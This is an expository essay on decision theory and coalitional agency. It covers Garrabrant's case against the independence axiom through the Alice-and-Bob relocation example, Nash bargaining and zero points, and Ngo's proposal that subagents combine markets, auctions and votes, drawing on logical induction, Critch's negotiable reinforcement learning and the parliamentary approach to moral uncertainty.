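Each E_L is an ordinary expectation over the outcomes of the lottery, and V is the geometric average of these expectations across the utility functions. V is the same as expected utility when there is only one utility function, but the order of the averages matters when there are several. When Alice and Bob toss a coin for an uncuttable cake, V is one half. If the average over outcomes were geometric too, each of them would score zero, because each might lose.

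### Atlanta, Boston and California

Garrabrant illustrates the definition with a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the ones below are invented to fit the story, with equal weights for Alice and Bob.

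| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Taking square roots wouldn't change the ranking, so the products are enough. Boston beats Atlanta, and California beats both. The couple will therefore move to California if Bob gets the job, but they also have to choose a fallback. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 and Bob's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, for a product of 0.492. With Boston, Alice gets 0.5 and Bob gets 0.86, for a product of 0.430. So they now prefer Atlanta to Boston. Bob already does very well in four cases out of five, so it seems fair for Alice to get her way in the fifth.

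The independence axiom rules out this change of mind. Both plans include the same 80% chance of California, so that chance should not affect the choice between Atlanta and Boston. It wouldn't if the couple maximized a weighted sum of utilities, because the California term would cancel out. But they maximize a product, so a further gain for Bob counts for less once his prospects improve. On these numbers, they switch to Atlanta when the chance of California exceeds one in nine.

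After the job falls through, a trader might try to exploit them by charging a penny to swap their Atlanta plan for Boston. They preferred Boston when those were the only two cities, so it seems they should pay to undo the choice they just made. Arguments like this, called money pumps, are the standard defence of the axiom.

Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse the offer, because they chose a policy for both cases and still regard it as fair after learning which case they are in. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless, because it still cares about a possibility after learning that it didn't come true. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* connects this answer to a theorem that Peter Hammond proved in 1988. Hammond showed that agents must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and base each choice only on what is still possible. The couple carry out their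 plans but give up the second condition, so the trader cannot exploit them. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice".

The couple could instead predict that they will choose Boston if the job falls through, and plan around it. But then they get a plan worth 0.430 when one worth 0.492 was available. Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment on the essay that this counts as a money pump on the usual definition, since such agents can pay for something they could have kept for free.

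Thornley also relayed an argument by Gustafsson against resolute choice. When the time comes to carry out its plan, a resolute agent either acts against its current preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed its preferences, in which case it is no longer defending the original ones. The essay's author replied that an agent can care about whole plans, so its preferences don't change along the way. This reply works fairly well for Alice and Bob, because the couple's preference was always about the whole arrangement, even if Bob still wishes they were going to Boston.

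Garrabrant extends the idea to agreements the couple would have made but didn't. Suppose they accept the job without discussing a fallback, and the funding disappears overnight. He thinks they might reasonably ask what they would have agreed to beforehand, and so go to Atlanta. This is harder to defend in practice, because Bob now has a strong incentive to argue that they would have agreed on Boston.

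### Objections

One commenter argued that the couple could keep the axiom by having a utility function that depends on whether the job offer came, following Bob's preferences if it did and Alice's if it didn't. Ordinary maximisation of this function would produce the same moves. People often defend independence in a similar way against the Allais paradox, a case in which most people violate it. Most people prefer a certain million euros to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. But when the same 89% chance of a million is removed from both options, they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Thornley's explanation is that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is especially disappointing, so it is a different outcome from just getting nothing.

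*On The Independence Axiom* replies that if outcomes can include anything about their context, no behaviour could violate the axiom. The invented utilities suggest a more specific difficulty, which is that the couple's utility function would have to depend on how likely they had thought the job offer was. Their fallback would be Boston with a 5% chance of California and Atlanta with an 80% chance, even though the offer fails to arrive in both cases.

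The commenter's point still holds if the couple bargain early enough. Suppose they agree on a complete plan for every situation before they know how likely the job is. Their Nash solution then lies on the Pareto frontier of complete plans, so by cousin_it's argument it maximises a single weighted sum of their utilities. The weights stay the same in every situation, so the couple behave like an expected utility maximiser, except that they use coin tosses to break ties. Garrabrant's own updatelessness favours this approach, because it involves honouring agreements that they would have made earlier. The case against independence is therefore less general than it first appears. It applies mainly to parties who treat each new set of prospects as a fresh bargain, as most real couples probably do.

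Another commenter argued that side payments would leave both Alice and Bob better off. With the invented numbers, they would choose Atlanta even if California were not an option, provided they could transfer utility one for one. Alice would compensate Bob until each had 0.55, giving a product of 0.30, twice Boston's. Garrabrant agrees that parties who can make such transfers at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate each other. He used where to live as his example because it is not obvious that compensation is possible for so large a decision.

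The same commenter objected to calling the couple's rule a preference, arguing that a group may have good practical reasons to adopt a wasteful procedure, but that this doesn't make the procedure a preference. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum would behave like a rational individual's preferences. Garrabrant asked whether Bob has preferences and, if he does, why the couple can't. This question is central for Ngo because he thinks Bob is also a coalition. If a compromise between Bob's ambitions and his love of home counts as a preference, it is hard to see why a compromise between Bob and Alice shouldn't. One could also conclude that neither compromise is a preference, and that the axioms describe only agents with no internal conflict.

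The dependence on a zero point is a more serious problem. Adding 0.5 to all of Bob's utilities doesn't change what he wants, but it raises the product for Atlanta to 0.60 and for Boston to only 0.40, so the couple choose Atlanta from the start and never change their minds. In Nash's theory, zero is whatever each party gets without an agreement. That is often clear enough for two companies, but much less so for two parts of one person, which can't walk away from each other. The choice of zero matters even with money. If each possible self of the coin bettor measured its gains from the $100 the bettor already has, the two selves would never agree to any bet, because one of them would always lose. Garrabrant suggests that zero should represent some achievable default world, but he lists the question of where the zero points come from among the flaws of his account.

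Zero points also affect how well the rule scales. When everyone's no-deal utility is zero, small groups can bargain internally and then with each other. With suitable weights, they reach the same result as if everyone had bargained at once, because multiplying the groups' products together gives the product for all individuals. The two procedures can give different results when each group has its own fallback to subtract.

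The outcome of a bargain also depends on the number of parties. Garrabrant imagines a person who gives two thirds of the weight to saving the world and one third to playing video games. The person might be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour spent on saving the world does one unit of good in the first kind, two in the second and so on up to five. If the love of games is a single subagent that cares about total playing time across all five worlds, the person plays full time in the first two and never in the others. If it is five subagents, each caring about one world and holding a fifth of the games' weight, the person spends none of their time on saving the first world, half on the second, then two thirds, three quarters and four fifths. Garrabrant prefers the second version because the person wants to play in this world, and extra play in some other possible world doesn't compensate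 for missing out here. A theory of coalitions therefore needs a principle for counting their members.

When a reader praised the solid theoretical grounding of these essays, Garrabrant replied that he didn't have much. He had delayed publishing them to develop some, then given up and posted what he had.

### What Ngo takes

Ngo was troubled that once Alice and Bob merge into one agent, a weighted sum of their utilities has no separate place for respecting each of them. He cites Garrabrant for the view that a rational agent should be able to lock in values such as fairness based on earlier agreements, or even hypothetical ones. This view is more modest than the formula because it lets a coalition value fairness between its members without requiring it to multiply their utilities.

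It also relies heavily on agents keeping old agreements. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what could make a bargain between subagents binding when nobody outside can enforce it. Later versions of an agent may be under great pressure to break promises made by earlier, more ignorant versions. Ngo tentatively answers that a person who breaks their past self's commitments has little reason to expect their future self to keep the ones they make now. He hopes that many agents would settle on keeping their word for this reason, but he has not shown that they would.

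## Markets, auctions and votes: how subagents could decide together

Ngo wants subagents to make decisions by incentive-compatible procedures, in which each participant does best by being honest. Agreements made this way are easier to keep because nobody gains by breaking them. For example, two children can share a cake by having one cut it and the other choose a piece. The cutter does best to cut evenly, because the chooser will take the better piece, so neither child has to trust the other.

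"I cut, you choose" meets that standard only if the cutter doesn't know the chooser's tastes. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob eats only chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can cut a piece with slightly more than half of the chocolate and no vanilla. Bob takes it, and Alice keeps nearly three quarters of the cake. If she doesn't know, she can put the same mix in both pieces, which guarantees each of them half of what they want. But giving Bob all the chocolate and Alice all the vanilla would have been just as good for her and twice as good for him. Procedures that don't depend on trust often miss divisions like this, which would help one person without hurting the other.

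### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo proposes that agents who merge should bargain over procedures instead of outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. Similarly, a country's constitution settles who will set taxes and how, rather than what next year's taxes will be.

This still leaves a bargaining problem, since Alice and Bob would each prefer a procedure in which they always choose. The Nash bargaining solution could settle it, but it depends on what each party gets without an agreement, so a party can gain by threatening to make the other's fallback worse. Ngo is interested in an alternative called ROSE values, which the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor introduced in 2022 to resist threats. Suppose Alice can gain $10 by doing $100 of damage to Bob. Under an older solution, the CoCo value, Bob would pay her $55 not to, and more if the damage were greater. Under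 ROSE he pays her about $10, which is what she gives up by leaving him alone, so she has no reason to look for more damaging threats.

In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks how ROSE relates to Garrabrant's rejection of the independence axiom, and leaves the question open. ROSE also gives up an axiom, action monotonicity, which requires roughly that a player never loses by having more options. Ngo describes this axiom as only "somewhat analogous" to independence.

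His other approach starts inside a single mind, where he suggests more specific procedures. Subagents would settle the agent's beliefs through a market, its choice of plan through an auction, and its values through a vote.

### A market for beliefs

The market comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which treats probabilities as prices. Every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone may buy or sell its share for 50 cents. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Ngo calls this Garrabrant induction.

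To build a logical inductor, the researchers used the fact that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one "supertrader" and finds prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. The reasoner can learn to give claims sensible probabilities long before it can prove or disprove them. If the remote digits of π are hard to predict, for example, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular remote digit is a 7, because traders could profit from any lasting bias. A trader can specialise in one narrow subject, which fits Ngo's suspicion that a world-model consists of many small, partial models.

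Subagents can also gain influence by forecasting well in a much simpler market. Suppose two of them have $50 each and bet on rain by Kelly's rule, one with a forecast of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their bets balance when a contract that pays $1 if it rains sells for 60 cents, the average of their forecasts weighted by wealth. If it rains, each one's wealth is multiplied by its forecast and divided by the price, which leaves the better forecaster with $75 and the other with $25. The better forecaster then has three times as much influence on the next price.

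Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't make decisions. Another problem with using it inside a mind is that the traders in the model care only about money, whereas a subagent may care what the agent believes. A subagent that likes staying at home could bid up the price of bets on rain. It would lose money on average, so it couldn't do this forever, but it could save its money for the days that matter most.

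### An auction for plans

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) offers a model that does make decisions. Its agent faces a long series of choices, each of which brings a reward between 0 and 1. Many competing hypotheses each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent follows the hypothesis that promises the most, and that hypothesis pays the amount it promised and receives the actual reward.

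A hypothesis that promises 0.8 and delivers 0.5 therefore loses 0.3 each time it wins the auction. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so this one soon stops winning. One that promises 0.5 and delivers 0.5 can keep bidding indefinitely. The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which limits how much the agent can lose to hypotheses that promise more than they deliver.

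Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if an agent can efficiently identify an option that reliably gives at least a certain reward, it learns to get at least that much on average. Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to some remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. With the auction, the agent learns to take the 0.6, as long as it can't predict the digits better than chance.

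Unlike the hypotheses in this model, Ngo's subagents would be strategic. A subagent that can deliver 0.8 when its best rival can deliver only 0.5 would make no profit by promising 0.8. It can promise 0.51, win anyway and keep the difference. The agent still follows the better plan, but the bid no longer indicates how good the plan is, and the winner can save its profits to push through a worse plan later. The standard remedy in economics is to charge the winner the second-highest bid. This makes honest bidding the best strategy in a single auction, but not necessarily in a long series.

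The model is also designed to maximize the reward from the current decision, regardless of its effect on later ones, so a ten-year plan could compete only if the agent treated the whole plan as one decision. The model takes the reward as given, but subagents with different values disagree about what deserves a reward, so Ngo needs a way to settle that too.

### A vote for values

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a voting system for someone unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates negotiate, then each votes for one option. An option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, as if someone had drawn a single ballot from a hat.

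Without the negotiation, each voter in this system does best by naming its true favourite, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. Most other voting systems sometimes reward voters for misstating their preferences. The drawback, which *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls "No Compromise", is that an option that is everybody's second choice can never win.

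Negotiation is meant to solve this. Suppose one faction has 60% of the votes and another has 40%, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. A random ballot is worth 0.6 to the majority and 0.4 to the minority. If there is a compromise worth 0.7 to each, both gain if they both switch their votes to it. Under majority rule, the larger faction would have chosen its favourite.

But each faction also gains by breaking the deal. If the minority votes for the compromise, the majority can vote for its own favourite and expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. If the majority votes for the compromise, the minority can do the same and expect 0.82. Each does better by voting for its favourite whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. That same incentive makes voting honest under a random ballot, but it also undermines the compromise. The factions need a way to cast a joint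 ballot or bind themselves by some other means, and Ngo has yet to explain how subagents could make binding agreements.

Ngo concedes that the system is also weak against threats. The minority could demand better terms and threaten to vote otherwise for something worth 0 to itself and −1 to the majority. If it carried out the threat, the minority would lose its own expected payoff of 0.4, but the majority's would fall from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the majority believes the threat, it should accept any deal worth more than 0.2 to it.

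Newberry and Ord worry instead that an option almost everyone rejects will occasionally win. They suggest letting the delegates negotiate as if a random ballot will decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. The delegates are imaginary, so they need never learn the real rule. Ngo can't use this trick so easily, because *Coalitional agency* assumes that subagents understand their situation. A faction with 60% of the votes would stop negotiating once it learned that the most votes win.

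### Would utility maximisers choose this?

Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers who bargained over how to decide together would converge on roughly this combination of market, auction and vote. His main support is a result known as negotiable reinforcement learning, from the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch's paper *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). A later version, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), considers a machine that acts for two parties with different beliefs.

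They proved that Harsanyi's fixed weights are right only when the parties have the same beliefs. In general, a Pareto-optimal machine judges each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has since observed. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and one forecasts rain with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3. If it rains, their weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25, the same shares the two Kelly bettors ended up with.

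Critch and Russell's example shows why anyone would agree to this. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the machine gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A machine that sees the cake and then maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can't give them both an expected 27.

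The proof starts from cousin_it's point that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' initial expected utilities. A single agent that is unsure whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is correct, and wants to serve whichever is right, would maximise the same sum if its probabilities for the two pictures equalled the weights. This agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations, and the updated probabilities are the new weights.

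This is good evidence for the market part of Ngo's hypothesis, because maximisers who disagree about facts would choose to give more influence to whichever of them predicts better. But the theorem doesn't lead to an auction or a vote. Ngo wanted such procedures because subagents might lie or meet cases they hadn't planned for. Neither can happen here, since the parties know each other's beliefs and choose one complete policy in advance. Critch and Russell also note that the parties must be willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled, when the loser may want to leave.

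Influence can also shift further than Ngo might like. If it rains ten days in a row and the two daily forecasts never change, the ratio between the weights grows to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Ngo hopes that even "dumb" subagents can keep influence that they locked in early, but in this model they lose it through their bets.

Jeremy Gillen raised a related worry about whether a coalition's goals would be stable. An ordinary maximiser has good reason to protect its utility function, because a future self with different goals would serve its present ones badly. A coalition whose balance of power depends on the weather has no fixed goals to protect. Critch's result partly answers this worry, because the parties agree in advance how their influence will shift, and that rule can stay fixed even as the coalition's priorities change. Ngo's subagents have no such complete plan, and those that gain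 power may want to rewrite the rules.

### Why not draw a leader?

The researcher Cole Wyeth doubts that a coalition would remain a coalition, since its members might pick a leader at random and the group would then behave like an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier.

Whether Ngo or Wyeth is right depends on whether there is a compromise that both factions prefer to drawing a leader. In the vote described above, the draw is worth 0.6 to one faction and 0.4 to the other, and the compromise is worth 0.7 to each, so Ngo is right. If the only compromise were worth 0.45 to each, no deal could improve on the draw for both, and Wyeth would be right. When the factions are dividing a single cake and their utilities are linear in their shares, the draw is already on the Pareto frontier, so no division is better for both.

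Good compromises are more likely when a coalition has many decisions to make, because its members care about different things. Suppose the first of two decisions accounts for 80% of what the majority cares about and 20% of what the minority cares about, and the second reverses these proportions. If a random leader makes both decisions, the factions again get 0.6 and 0.4. If each faction instead makes the decision it cares about more, both get 0.8.

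Drawing a new leader for every action would prevent a permanent dictatorship, but it could be far more dangerous. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* illustrates the problem with a "doomsday button". If 1% of the ballots are for pressing it, the agent has a 63% chance of pressing it within a hundred draws. The paper suggests drawing once from complete policies instead, which amounts to Wyeth's random leader.

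Ngo's reply doesn't rule out a better-designed leader. The factions could appoint one that maximises the sum of their utilities, and it would choose the compromise, because 0.7 + 0.7 is more than 1 + 0. A lack of trust stops them, just as it stops a couple from making one spouse dictator. Ngo accepts that coalitions are unstable, as countries often fall into dictatorship, but argues that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. Another commenter pointed out that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, which is a short period from which to infer a general law of agency.

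### Where the subagents stop

Wyeth also objected that some useful agents have no subagents. A basic chess engine, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. If every agent had to consist of smaller agents, the division would also never end.

Ngo answered that it ends with subagents whose tasks are too simple to require new concepts. One that picks up a cup looks only about a second ahead, and he is willing to call it a utility maximiser that gets 1 for picking up the cup, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. A strong chess engine can ignore rules of thumb because it calculates so far ahead, but no agent can calculate that far ahead in the wider world. It therefore helps to have a subagent that can warn that a clever plan is of a kind that usually fails, even when it can't find a flaw in the plan itself. This is a reasonable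 reply, but it makes the theory less general, because the same laws apply only above a certain level of complexity.

Wyeth later became more doubtful that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, partly because an agent that is part of the world can rarely be sure that the truth is among its hypotheses. Wyeth now sees more value in methods that combine partial experts, of which the market-based Garrabrant induction is an extreme case, but remains unconvinced by coalitional agency.

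Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* instead calls for a theory in which a group is the same kind of mathematical object as its members. A model in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent.

Parts of Ngo's procedure pass this test. A group of Kelly bettors bets like one larger bettor, as in Garrabrant's example of Marge, so a market can act as a trader in a bigger market. Random ballots can also be nested. If a faction with 60% of the votes is split two to one, drawing a faction and then one of its members gives the two sides chances of 40% and 20%, the same as drawing one ballot from all the voters.

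Newberry and Ord's version, in which the option with the most votes wins, does not nest as well. In their example, three equally likely theories rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This parliament can choose between any two options, but it has no consistent ranking that could be used in a larger parliament.
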